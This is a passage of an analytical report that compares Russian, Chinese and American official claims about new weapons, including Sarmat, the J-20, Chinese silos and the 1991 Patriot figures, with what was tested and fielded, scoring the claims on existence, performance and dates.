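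Nobody outside Russia has published a measurement of Avangard's speed or manoeuvres, and no enemy has tried to shoot one down, so its performance score is blank. In the 2018 speech, Putin quoted a 2004 statement that Russian forces would receive hypersonic weapons of intercontinental range "in the near future". The first complete regiment came seventeen years after that statement. This does not count as slippage because the statement set no deadline, but it shows how long a period "the near future" can cover in a Russian weapons programme.

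Kristensen and colleagues report that the army has deployed the Peresvet laser with at least five divisions of road-mobile ICBMs. The defence ministry says that the laser covers the missiles' movements, which may mean that it dazzles spy satellites. Putin claimed in 2018 that troops already had it in 2017, which is difficult to check, but the later deployments make it plausible. He made no claim about the laser's performance, so only the deployment claim can be scored.

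### Burevestnik and Poseidon

The two nuclear-powered weapons are real programmes, but they have had serious accidents and long delays. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests of Burevestnik. After one of these tests, the missile sank at sea, and an attempt to recover it near the village of Nenoksa killed five scientists and two soldiers. This record casts doubt on Putin's statement that Burevestnik's engine reached its design power during a flight in late 2017, though no public evidence confirms or refutes it.

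In October 2023 Putin announced a successful test of the Burevestnik cruise missile without giving details, and he announced another in October 2025. Builders have been working since 2021 on what looks like a launch site beside a nuclear warhead store north of Moscow. The site has nine launch pads, but only four of the nine suspected launcher garages were complete by March 2026.

The submarines built to carry Poseidon are further along than the drone itself. The navy received the first, the *Belgorod*, in July 2022, and it can reportedly carry six of the drones. That November the crew apparently had to abort a test, and a trial in January 2023 used a mock-up. The second submarine, the *Khabarovsk*, was due for delivery in the autumn of 2021, but its builders did not launch it until November 2025. Putin announced a successful Poseidon test in October 2025, a few days after the Burevestnik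 test. As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that the weapon was operational. A TASS report in 2018 gave 2027 as the year of delivery to the navy, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

Putin's own statements about the pair have become less optimistic. Starchak (2026) notes in *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization* that in early 2024 Putin said testing was nearly over. At the end of 2025, after reported successes with both, Putin told a meeting of the defence ministry's board that work to "perfect" the systems would continue. Starchak expects the submarines to have no Poseidons to carry for the next few years.

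### Sarmat: twelve statements in six years

Sarmat was the most conventional of the six, but decades of Soviet experience building heavy ICBMs were a weaker reason to believe in it than they might have seemed. Its Soviet predecessor, the Voevoda, came from Ukraine, whose designers and manufacturers cut their ties with Russia in 2014. According to Starchak, the Russian side had to start development almost from scratch. The Krasmash plant in Krasnoyarsk, which makes Sarmat, was due to finish modernising by 2019 but still had not in early 2026.

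The Sarmat programme was already late when Putin spoke. RussianSpaceWeb's *Sarmat intercontinental ballistic missile* gives 2016 as the year the missile was first due to enter service, while Kristensen and colleagues give 2018. By March 2018 the "active phase of testing" amounted to one known ejection test, in which a charge throws a dummy missile out of its silo. The video Putin played switched to animation just after the dummy came out. Officials had promised a first real flight before the end of 2018, but it took place more than three years late, on 20 April 2022.

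In 2020, officials began giving deployment dates. In the table, "combat duty" is the Russian term for the status of a missile unit that is armed and on alert. "Experimental combat duty" means that the military has the weapon but its designers are still working on it.

| When | Who | Statement | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Aleksei Krivoruchko, deputy defence minister | First serially produced missiles deployed in 2021 | At least 4 years 11 months late |
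| December 2020 | Sergei Karakayev, commander of the rocket forces | Deployed in 2022 | At least 3 years 11 months late |
| August 2021 | Shoigu | Flight tests finished and first regiment deployed in 2022 | At least 3 years 11 months late |
| April 2022 | Putin | On combat duty by the end of 2022 | At least 3 years 11 months late |
| November 2022 | Head of the Makeyev bureau, the designer | In serial production | Not confirmed |
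| September 2023 | Yury Borisov, head of the space agency Roscosmos | On combat alert | False |
| October 2023 | Putin | On duty "in the near future" | No deadline |
| December 2023 | Karakayev | Work "practically completed" | Too vague to score |
| February 2024 | Putin | Already deployed | False |
| October 2025 | Putin | Not yet deployed, but "soon" | First part true; no deadline |
| November 2025 | Putin | Experimental combat duty in 2025, full combat duty in 2026 | First part apparently missed; second open |
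| May 2026 | Karakayev and Putin | First regiment on combat duty by the end of 2026 | Open until 31 December |

The first four dates come from four different people, including the president, and all four proved wrong. None was much more than two years away when it was given, and officials replaced each one as it approached. A forecaster who believed the latest official date would have expected Sarmat within about two years at any time since the beginning of 2020.

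In 2022 and 2023, officials said the Sarmat missile was already in production or on duty. These statements are more serious than a missed date because the officials could have checked them. The head of the Makeyev bureau declared serial production when the missile had flown once. Borisov, who had earlier promised 100 Armata tanks by 2020, said in September 2023 that the missile was on combat alert. Five weeks later Putin publicly corrected him, saying that some "administrative and bureaucratic procedures" remained.

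The Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* compared these claims with satellite images of the first regiment, at Uzhur in southern Siberia, which showed that more than paperwork remained. In September and October 2023, builders were still doing major work at four of the regiment's six silos and had not begun full reconstruction of the other two. On 7 October the defence ministry wrote of "final stages" of construction. TASS nevertheless reported in November that the regiment was on experimental combat duty and would go on full duty in December.

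These claims misled even sceptics. In *Russia's Sarmat Missile Saga Reflects an Industry in Crisis*, Starchak (2023) was scathing about the programme and argued that Moscow probably did not know what its own missile could do. But Starchak also accepted the false claim that Russia had put Sarmat into service, and treated this as reckless after a single successful flight.

In February 2024, according to RussianSpaceWeb, Putin said that Sarmat was already deployed and promised to show it on duty soon. Twenty months later, he told wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital, "It’s not yet deployed, but it will be soon." The Moscow Times reported the remark in *Putin Says Sarmat Nuclear Missile ’Not Yet Deployed,’ Walking Back Past Claims*. The remark is strong evidence that Sarmat was still not deployed, since a president has little reason to understate the progress of a weapon he favours.

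Karakayev gives a long interview every December on the state of the rocket forces, but in 2024 and 2025 he did not mention the Sarmat upgrade. Kristensen and colleagues inferred that there had been no important progress to announce. A forecaster would have done better to rely on that omission than on Putin's announcement of February 2024.

### Five flights, two successes

Outsiders know of five attempts to fly a complete Sarmat. The first, in April 2022 from Plesetsk in northern Russia, succeeded. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, promised at least three more that year, but none took place. In February 2023 a second missile probably failed, according to American officials, and RussianSpaceWeb cites rumours that its second stage did not start. In September 2024 a third exploded in or just above its silo at Plesetsk, leaving a large crater. On 28 November 2025 witnesses filmed a missile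 crashing close to its silo near Dombarovsky, and analysts generally think it was a Sarmat. The fifth attempt, on 12 May 2026, succeeded.

Sources disagree on how many Sarmat tests have failed. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026) counts at least two and leaves out the February 2023 failure, while Liang counts at least three. Sources also disagree on the date of the 2024 explosion. Liang puts it in November, which looks like a mistake, and RUSI's *Russia’s Sarmat Test Failure* puts it on 24 September. RussianSpaceWeb cites satellite pictures of the crater from the morning of 21 September and a heat sensor that detected fires there the evening before, so 20 September is the most likely date. Another test may have failed in October 2023, but no reliable source has confirmed it. Kristensen and colleagues caption the 2026 launch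 as coming from Plesetsk, but RussianSpaceWeb and Liang place it at Dombarovsky, and the test silo at Plesetsk was in ruins.

Two successes in five attempts is a 40% success rate. Earlier heavy missiles were tested far more. Starchak gives 36 successful flights for the first version of the Voevoda before it entered service and 20 for the last. Arms Control Today's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* cites the Russian defence ministry's website for the figure of 20.

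Russian crews seem to have needed several attempts to launch the fifth missile. Authorities issued warnings closing areas along the flight path in mid-April 2026, cancelled them, and issued new ones at the end of the month and again in May. Hours after the launch, Karakayev told Putin that the result would allow the rocket forces to put the first regiment on duty at Uzhur by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

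Putin used the occasion to make new performance claims, saying that the missile's range exceeded 35,000 km and that its warheads together had more than four times the yield of any Western equivalent. No target is more than about 20,000 km away, so a range of 35,000 km is useful only for taking the longer route over the South Pole. Khrushchev's "global rocket" of 1962 was meant to do much the same, and the Voevoda family has long had a reputation for this ability, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

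All the known flights aimed at the Kura test site on the Kamchatka peninsula, about 5,700 km from Plesetsk and slightly farther from Dombarovsky. These flights can't establish the missile's maximum range, so the score has to stay blank. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, cites a Western estimate of about 11,000 miles, or roughly 18,000 km, which is half of what Putin claimed. Kristensen and colleagues expect the missile to carry about ten warheads, the same number as the Voevoda, although Russian officials have spoken of up to 15. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium likewise sees the missile mainly as a way to keep an ability Russia already has.

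### One silo at Uzhur

Kristensen and colleagues examined the images in March 2026 and found all six silos of the first regiment at an advanced stage of construction, but judged that no Sarmat was on combat duty. In November the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, published an analysis of newer images. Those from 6 June show at least six vehicles around the open silo 13C at Uzhur. One is a loader that lifts missile sections into a silo, with its empty platform almost upright. Another carries a red cover, about three metres across, of a kind that protects a missile section in transit. Shoaib also reports a crane, which crews have used to fit payloads to other missiles.

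The IISS concluded that the crew might already have loaded the missile. This is reasonable, but no picture shows a Sarmat, and a crew practising with a dummy would probably leave the same traces. Militarnyi's headline, that combat deployment has begun, goes further than the evidence. Images from 22 October show similar activity at a silo at Dombarovsky, where Russia had either just tested another missile or was about to. Shoaib writes that Russia has previously put ICBMs into service after three successful flights, so a third success could mean Sarmat is close to entering service.

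Karakayev's promise for the end of 2026 falls due within weeks. Read strictly, it requires six missiles on alert, one in each of the regiment's silos. One or two would be enough on the loosest reading, if the ministry declared the regiment on duty. Russia plans 46 Sarmats in all, and Starchak thinks installing even thirty could take about ten years.

### Oreshnik, the weapon nobody advertised

Russia has used only one of the six weapons, Kinzhal, in war. It has also used Oreshnik, another new missile, which was not in the 2018 speech. Oreshnik is a ballistic missile with a shorter range than an ICBM, and Russia fired it at Ukraine in November 2024. It releases at least six warheads, each of which can carry several smaller munitions. The Pentagon concluded that its designers had based it on the RS-26 Rubezh. Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the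 Brink of Collapse*, writes that Russia had stopped work on the RS-26 by 2018, the year of the speech, to spend the money on more advanced weapons.

After this silence, officials made a series of announcements about Oreshnik. In December 2024 Putin said that it could be in Belarus "as soon as the second half of 2025". In August 2025 he announced that the first series had entered service. Four months later General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, reported that a first brigade had been formed. According to Starchak, the brigade used several launchers at a test range. On 30 December the defence ministry released a video of the missile in Belarus, and Kristensen and colleagues think the footage matches a site that outside researchers had already identified. Starchak is more doubtful, because officials at a presentation there showed no launchers. Russia fired the missile at Ukraine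 again in January 2026.

If the video is genuine, Putin met his deadline for Oreshnik in Belarus with a day to spare, while no official has yet met a deadline for Sarmat. The most likely explanation is that Oreshnik is based on a missile that engineers had already developed. Before November 2024, forecasters could not have used official promises to estimate when Oreshnik would arrive, because officials had made none about it.

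### The scores

| Weapon | Existence, at the stage claimed in 2018 | Performance | Dates given later | Fielded by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal | True | Below 100%: at least one confirmed interception | Not scored | Yes |
| Avangard | True | Not measured | Not scored | Yes, about 12 missiles |
| Peresvet | Probably true | No claim made | Not scored | Yes, with at least five divisions |
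| Sarmat | True of an ejection test, not of a flight | Not measured | Missed by at least 4 years 11 months | Strictly no; loosely, perhaps one missile |
| Poseidon | True of a development programme | Not measured | 2027, still open | No, though one of its submarines is in service |
| Burevestnik | Programme real; success of the 2017 flight doubtful | Not measured | No firm date | No |

If "fielded" requires a complete unit with its weapons, three of the six qualify (50%). If a single missile in a silo is enough, and the IISS is right about Uzhur, four do (67%). The definition matters more for the day of the speech in March 2018. None of the six was demonstrably in service then by a strict standard, because Kinzhal was on trial and nobody could check the laser. A looser standard would count both, which are the two Putin named as in service.

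The choice also affects how late Sarmat is. If a loaded silo is enough, the delay would end in June 2026, about four years and five months after Krivoruchko's date, but if the whole regiment has to be on duty, the delay is still growing.

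## Chinese statements, Chinese silence and what was fielded

Chinese leaders have seldom given anything like Putin's speech introducing six weapons, most of them years before troops could use them. Outsiders have often learned of a new Chinese weapon from a leaked photograph, a test or an American official, with Beijing commenting afterwards or not at all. Forecasters therefore have fewer promises to score, and they also have to judge what the silence means.

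Chang and Dotson (2012) wrote *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress. They traced, year by year, what American officials, private analysts and the Chinese government had said about four weapons that commentators had called surprises. They used only public sources and treated official American statements as reliable. Because they chose weapons already known as surprises, their study can't show how often China surprises people. They mention, for example, that Chinese factories still struggled to make modern jet engines, but none of their four cases is a slow programme like that.

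### A submarine, a satellite and a missile for hitting carriers

In July 2004 a photograph of an unfamiliar diesel-electric attack submarine, the first of the Yuan class, appeared on the Chinese internet. The Pentagon had not mentioned the class in its 2003 report on the Chinese armed forces, and had expected the attack submarine fleet of 2010 to consist of three older types. The first Yuan entered service in about 2006 and the fourth in 2010. Chinese officials had made no claim to score, but a forecaster who took their silence to mean that no new submarine was coming would have been wrong within about two years. Chinese journals had, however, discussed new diesel submarines and a propulsion system that lets them stay under water for weeks, and the Pentagon had hinted in its 2002 report that newer boats would have it.

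Beijing's statements about weapons in space were misleading. Its defence white papers, the government's periodic statements of military policy, called for the peaceful use of space and opposed anti-satellite weapons. On 11 January 2007 a Chinese SC-19 missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 850 km up, creating more debris than any earlier event in space. The foreign ministry confirmed the test twelve days later and said it threatened no country. The test was China's fourth of such a weapon since September 2004, according to Chang and Dotson, and American analysts knew of all four.

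The white papers oppose a kind of weapon but don't quite deny that China has it, so they contain no claim about its existence that can be marked false. The Soviet "no need" statement about Cuba also made no such claim. Chang and Dotson point out that China kept proposing treaties that would restrict weapons based in space but not missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Private analysts who relied on the official line were proved wrong in 2007, but the Pentagon had projected in 2003 that China would field an anti-satellite system between 2005 and 2010.

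The DF-21D is a ballistic missile meant to hit moving ships, above all American aircraft carriers, at a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. In December 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said it had reached initial operational capability. A 2009 estimate had put that milestone in 2012, and in August 2010 private analysts still thought it was "a ways off".

Chinese accounts contradicted each other. In February 2011 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran the headline "New missile 'ready by 2015'". The same article reported that the DF-21D was "already deployed in the army", so the 2015 date presumably referred to a different missile. Five months later General Chen Bingde, the chief of the general staff, said the DF-21D was still in development. Only Chen's statement counts as an official claim. If Willard was right, it understated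 the missile's progress by at least seven months. But Willard and Chen may have been applying different standards to the same missile. As of January 2011 China had tested it only over land, never against a moving ship.

Taylor Fravel, an MIT political scientist who studies the Chinese armed forces, responded to talk of Chinese surprises by saying there had been fewer than the press reported. The study's evidence mostly supports him. Of the four weapons, only the Yuan seems to have been unknown to American officials. Chang and Dotson conclude that the government knew about the others but underestimated how fast the DF-21D and the J-20, a stealth fighter, would arrive. They found no official public forecast for the DF-21D, so they relied on Vice Admiral David Dorsett, then head of US naval intelligence, who admitted that the Navy had been "pretty consistent" in underestimating how fast such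 weapons would arrive. There are enough dated forecasts for the J-20 to measure the error.

### The J-20: a general's forecast and a secretary's

In 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, wanted to stop buying the F-22, then the world's only stealth fighter in service, and argued that China was far behind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo*, in April he cited intelligence that China would have an equivalent in service around 2020, and in June he said China would have no stealth aircraft in 2020 and "a few hundred" by 2025. In a July speech in Chicago, quoted by Inside Defense, he forecast only "a handful" by 2025.

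On 9 November 2009 General He Weirong, deputy commander of the Chinese air force, told state television that a new fighter would soon make its first flight and could be in service within eight to ten years. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Fifth-Generation Fighters and the Changing Strategic Balance* called the statement a startling departure from the usual secrecy. It was also the best kind of date claim, because it came from a named officer responsible for the aircraft and set a window of November 2017 to November 2019.

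Two weeks later, unnamed air force officials retracted the forecast. He had called the aircraft "fourth-generation", the Chinese term for a stealth fighter like the F-22, which Americans call fifth-generation. Sun (2009), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, quoted the officials as saying that the phrase referred to an improved J-10, an existing fighter without stealth. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2009) repeated this as a clarification. Anyone who believed the correction would have dismissed the most accurate Chinese forecast on record for the aircraft.

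The J-20 first flew in public on 11 January 2011, while Gates was in Beijing. Earlier forecasts had put the flight in 2012. A Pentagon official said that the Chinese civilians at the meeting, including President Hu Jintao, did not seem to know about it. Chang and Dotson doubt that Hu was unaware, because two other senior leaders had been at the test site the day before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gates told the Senate a month later that the flight had come perhaps six months to a year early, and he now predicted that about 50 of the fighters would be deployed by 2020 and "maybe a couple of hundred" by 2025.

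The J-20 has three possible dates for entry into service. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, gives late 2016. Xinhua's *China's J-20 fighter jet put into service* (2017) reported the defence ministry's announcement on 28 September 2017 that the aircraft was in service and flight tests were continuing. CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* found it unclear whether the J-20 had reached initial operational capability by then. Lin and Singer, in *China's J-20 stealth fighter jet has officially entered service*, reported an air force spokesman's announcement in early 2018 that frontline squadrons had the aircraft. He Weirong's forecast was about a year too cautious, six weeks too cautious or exactly right, depending on which date is used.

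| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | In service in 2015 | One to three years too early |
| April 2009 | Gates | In service around 2020 | Two to four years too late |
| July 2009 | Gates | None by 2020, a handful by 2025 | About 50 built by the end of 2019, about 300 in service by late 2025 |
| November 2009 | He Weirong | In service 2017–2019 | Correct, or up to a year too late |
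| May 2010 | Wayne Ulman, US Air Force intelligence | Deployed around 2018 | Correct, or up to about a year too late |
| February 2011 | Gates | About 50 by 2020, perhaps 200 by 2025 | Right for 2020, about a third too low for 2025 |

The 1997 American forecast was at least as accurate as the one Gates used in 2009. By May 2010, American intelligence analysts had moved their estimate to the middle of General He's range, possibly just because they believed him.

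China has not said how many J-20s it intends to buy, so all the figures are outside estimates. Newdick cites a satellite-based count of about 195 in May 2024, and a RUSI estimate that around 300 were in service in late 2025 and factories were building about 120 a year. Andreas Rupprecht, who tracks Chinese aircraft by their serial numbers, thinks the air force had received about 500 by mid-2026. This looks high, because Rupprecht had identified the 300th airframe only in the autumn of 2025, and at RUSI's rate the total would be closer to 400. Even 400 is far more than any official on either side publicly predicted in 2009.

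### Goals without numbers

White papers also set dates. The 2008 paper set targets of a "solid foundation" for military development by 2010, "major mechanization" and major progress in "informatization" by 2020, and full modernisation by mid-century. Informatization means building computers and communications networks into weapons and the way the forces fight.

The 2020 goals can't be scored fairly because the white paper did not say how many vehicles or units would count as "major mechanization". The phrase could mean anything from putting most of the army's soldiers in vehicles to replacing old equipment throughout the forces. Beijing could declare success whatever had happened, and no foreign count could prove it wrong. Russia's target of 70% "modern" equipment at least included a number. The Chinese goals belong with the claims left out of the success rate. The armed forces' next goal,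 which ANI (2026) calls the "centennial military building goal", is due in 2027, and its name does not specify anything measurable.

In September 2009 Liang Guanglie, then the defence minister, said that China had "basically all the kinds of equipment possessed by Western countries", much of it at or near advanced world standards, according to the Jamestown Foundation. China had no stealth fighter in service for at least another seven years. Even with its qualifiers, Liang's claim was an overstatement, and a less useful guide than He Weirong's statement seven weeks later.

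### The "minimum level"

For decades China has said that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that a November 2025 white paper repeated both points. The government has never said how many weapons it considers the minimum.

Meanwhile, China's nuclear force has grown faster than any other country's. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate nearly tripled, from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for an older liquid-fuel missile. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated. They have barely acknowledged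 the silos but have not denied that they exist.

Beijing can argue that its arsenal is still the minimum needed to retaliate. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the American total at about 3,700 warheads, so China's 620 are about 17% of that, and China keeps nearly all of them stored away from their missiles. The minimum might also rise if American weapons and missile defences improve. But then "minimum" places no limit on the arsenal, and the claim is as hard to disprove as "major mechanization". A forecaster in 2020 who took it to mean that the arsenal would stay about the same size would have been badly wrong.

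The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images from several companies and saw no widespread loading, though crews could have loaded silos between images. Their total exceeds 600 only if they assign up to 160 warheads to those silos, so their estimate is not fully independent of the Pentagon's.

A recent Chinese denial is even harder to judge, because the seismic evidence does not settle whether a test took place. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and a Chinese ambassador called the charge "completely groundless". The international body that monitors such tests had recorded two small tremors near the test site that day but could not tell what caused them. Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a small earthquake.

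### What rolled through Beijing in September 2025

Wu Zeke, a senior officer of the joint staff, made an unusually clear claim about the military parade of 3 September 2025. *China's Sept 3 parade to highlight domestically produced equipment* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Wu as saying in June that all the weapons on show would be "domestically produced, active-duty main battle gear". Wu repeated this in August, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). This is an existence claim at the fielded stage about every weapon in the parade, so a single exception makes it false.

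Two of the long-range missiles are probably exceptions. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, a table published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, lists the DF-5C and the DF-61 as entering service but not yet operational. The DF-5C is a silo-based ICBM with a very large warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think a handful of its silos may be finished, and that crews might already have loaded them. The DF-61 is a mobile ICBM whose launcher looks identical to the older DF-41's. The four in the parade apparently came from a brigade at Chifeng in northern China, and a satellite picture from March 2026 shows either a DF-41 or a DF-61 at the brigade's base.

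Two other new names are more likely to fit Wu's description. The army showed a canister marked DF-31BJ. The "J" probably stands for the Chinese word for "well", the military's term for a silo. If the Pentagon is right about the loaded silos, this missile could already be in service in large numbers. The DF-26D is a new version of a missile for which China has about 300 launchers, but nobody outside China has established how many carry the new version.

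Wu's "all" was therefore probably false if "active-duty" is read strictly. If the term means only that a unit owns the weapon, the claim may have been true of every missile on the list. The parade also included a laser weapon and a submarine drone about 20 metres long. National Security Journal's *China's Military 'Quantum Leap' Doesn't Add Up* quotes Robert Peters, an American defence analyst, as saying it was unclear how many of the systems were real and how many were mock-ups.

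The parade included two missiles that were probably not ready, and it also left out one that probably was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China's 2025 Victory Day Parade* notes that China had not yet displayed the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. That December, according to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon judged that a conventional version was in service and that an anti-ship version was operational.

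### Performance: mostly blanks

Most performance scores are blank because Chinese forces have not used any of these weapons in combat and Chinese officials publish few figures that a test could contradict. Wu said that the parade weapons had "higher strike precision" and "greater combat effectiveness", without saying higher or greater than what. According to 2010 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, China had not released even basic performance data for the J-10 three years after announcing its existence.

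Outsiders can measure some capabilities. The SC-19 hit its satellite, which is hard to fake, and a missile's range is visible when it flies far enough. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, the first test of the missile's full range. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives 2016 as the year China deployed the JL-2, and a newer missile had replaced it by the time of the test.

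Stealth, accuracy against a moving ship and reliability under attack are much harder to observe. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but added that the US Air Force had had little chance to assess it. The aircraft now has Chinese engines and newer electronics, so his judgement may be out of date. The production figures show that China can build stealth fighters quickly, but not how well they would do against an F-22.

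The best-documented defect became public in early 2024, when press reports described an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work well enough for an effective launch. In April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in the Yumen field, one of the three in the desert, and they think the covers hid repairs to the lids. The Pentagon later wrote that such repairs had probably made the silo force more ready. Official silence had concealed a weakness, and counting finished silos would have overstated how many missiles China could launch.

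## American promises about American weapons

American officials routinely attach dates and numbers to weapons, which Chinese officials seldom do, because American officials have to ask Congress for the money in public. Auditors working for Congress then publish how the programs turned out. As a result, the United States has a better-documented record of broken promises than Russia or China, but not necessarily a worse one.

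### A shield against every missile

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan surprised his audience at the end of a televised defence of the military budget by proposing weapons that could shoot down nuclear missiles. Until then the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quotes him asking American scientists to "give us the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

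Reagan set no deadline and warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century, so delay can't be measured. He promised only a research effort on the loosest reading, and that took place, but on the strictest reading he promised a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless, which nobody has built in the 43 years since. According to a historical note accompanying Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), spending exceeded $60 billion by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

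Since 2004, the United States has placed 44 long-range interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. They owe a good deal to research from the SDI years, but they are meant to stop only a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. Even if every interceptor hit, they could destroy at most 44 warheads, and Russia has over 300 ICBMs, many carrying several warheads each.

### Forty-one Scuds out of forty-two

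Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, and in the 1980s the US Army upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 81 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged most of them. On 15 February, President George H.W. Bush visited Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, and told its workers that the record was "42 Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted". The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's transcript, *Remarks to Raytheon Missile Systems Plant Employees* (1991), shows that he conceded that not every interception destroyed the missile completely, but said that critics who had doubted Patriot would work in battle were wrong.

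Officials kept lowering the figure over the next fourteen months. The table combines the history in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* with figures that Hildreth (1992) collected for the same committee in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*.

| When | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
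| Bush, 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42, or 98% |
| Testimony to Congress after the war | 96% |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| Army's overall estimate, 1992 | Up to 52% of Scuds destroyed, with high confidence in only 25% |

In September 1992 Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the cases in which the Army was most confident. According to a summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of engagements. In one case, searchers had recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The two groups make up the Army's 25%.

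Dividing each figure by Bush's 98% gives a performance score of 9% for the 9% figure, 26% for the 25% figure, and 53% for the Army's overall estimate. GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to determine Patriot's true success rate, so the 9% is not an estimate of that rate, which could be higher.

The original figure was so high partly because of how the missile worked. A Patriot of that period exploded near its target and sprayed fragments, and its computer recorded a "probable kill" if the explosion happened near the point where the target should have been. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. The modified Scuds also tended to break up on the way down, and the committee found that crews fired at least 45% of their 158 Patriots at debris or false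 targets. Some crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

The Army then treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Its survey in Saudi Arabia depended on one engineer, who worked there for 24 days and reached each site days or weeks after impact, often after people had filled in the craters. Some warheads may have landed unseen in the desert, and witnesses told Hildreth that some contained only concrete.

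There were reasons to doubt the Patriot's reported success even during the war. On 20 January 1991 a military spokesman in Riyadh announced that Patriots had shot down nine of ten Scuds and that he had no reports of damage. Reporters replied that they had just come from a crater ten feet deep, beside a building with its back wall blown out. Five days later Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly cautioned at a Pentagon briefing that even hours afterwards it was very hard to tell exactly what had happened. Forecasters had reason to apply his warning to every success rate announced during the war.

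Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied videos of about half of the 47 engagements and found no convincing evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead. One reasonable argument in Patriot's defence came from Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, who pointed out that a Scud travels 35 metres between frames of ordinary video, so a clean hit can look like a late miss. That might explain a miss of 30 or 40 metres. But Postol put the median miss at 600 metres, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992), a distance a Scud takes about seventeen frames to cover.

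Zimmerman also argued that the Scuds fired at Israel did less damage than their earlier record suggested they would, so something must have been stopping them. This is a better argument, but it does not seem to have convinced the Israelis. An Israeli defence analyst told the committee that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more.

Raytheon preferred to judge Patriot by its effect on the war, in which the coalition held together and Israel stayed out of the fighting. That may be the best case for the missile, but it is a different claim from saying that Patriot intercepted 41 of 42 targets. Patriot could have had this effect even if it missed nearly every warhead, provided that people believed it was working.

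The committee thought Bush probably did not know his figure was false, whereas Khrushchev was in a position to know how few ICBMs he had. A sincere speaker can still give false numbers if the people supplying them have an interest in them. The Army had left the assessment of Patriot's performance to a small team from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon. Hildreth notes that Patriot's reputation helped justify more money for the missile and for SDI.

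The 1991 results do not apply to today's Patriot. Engineers have greatly improved the system since then, and a Patriot shot down a Kinzhal over Kyiv in 2023.

### Twelve years to a first unit

GAO now audits the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes with a combined price of more than $2.4 trillion. The major programmes are now expected to take an average of just over 12 years from start to initial operational capability.

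Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) mistakenly presents a duration as a delay in its headline.

The 43 major programmes that have already reached initial operational capability took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and are expected to take 149 months on average. The eventual average will probably be higher, because this figure omits programmes without a published date. Six of those are getting new dates, most of them after long delays. The longer forecast is therefore weak evidence that managers have become realistic.

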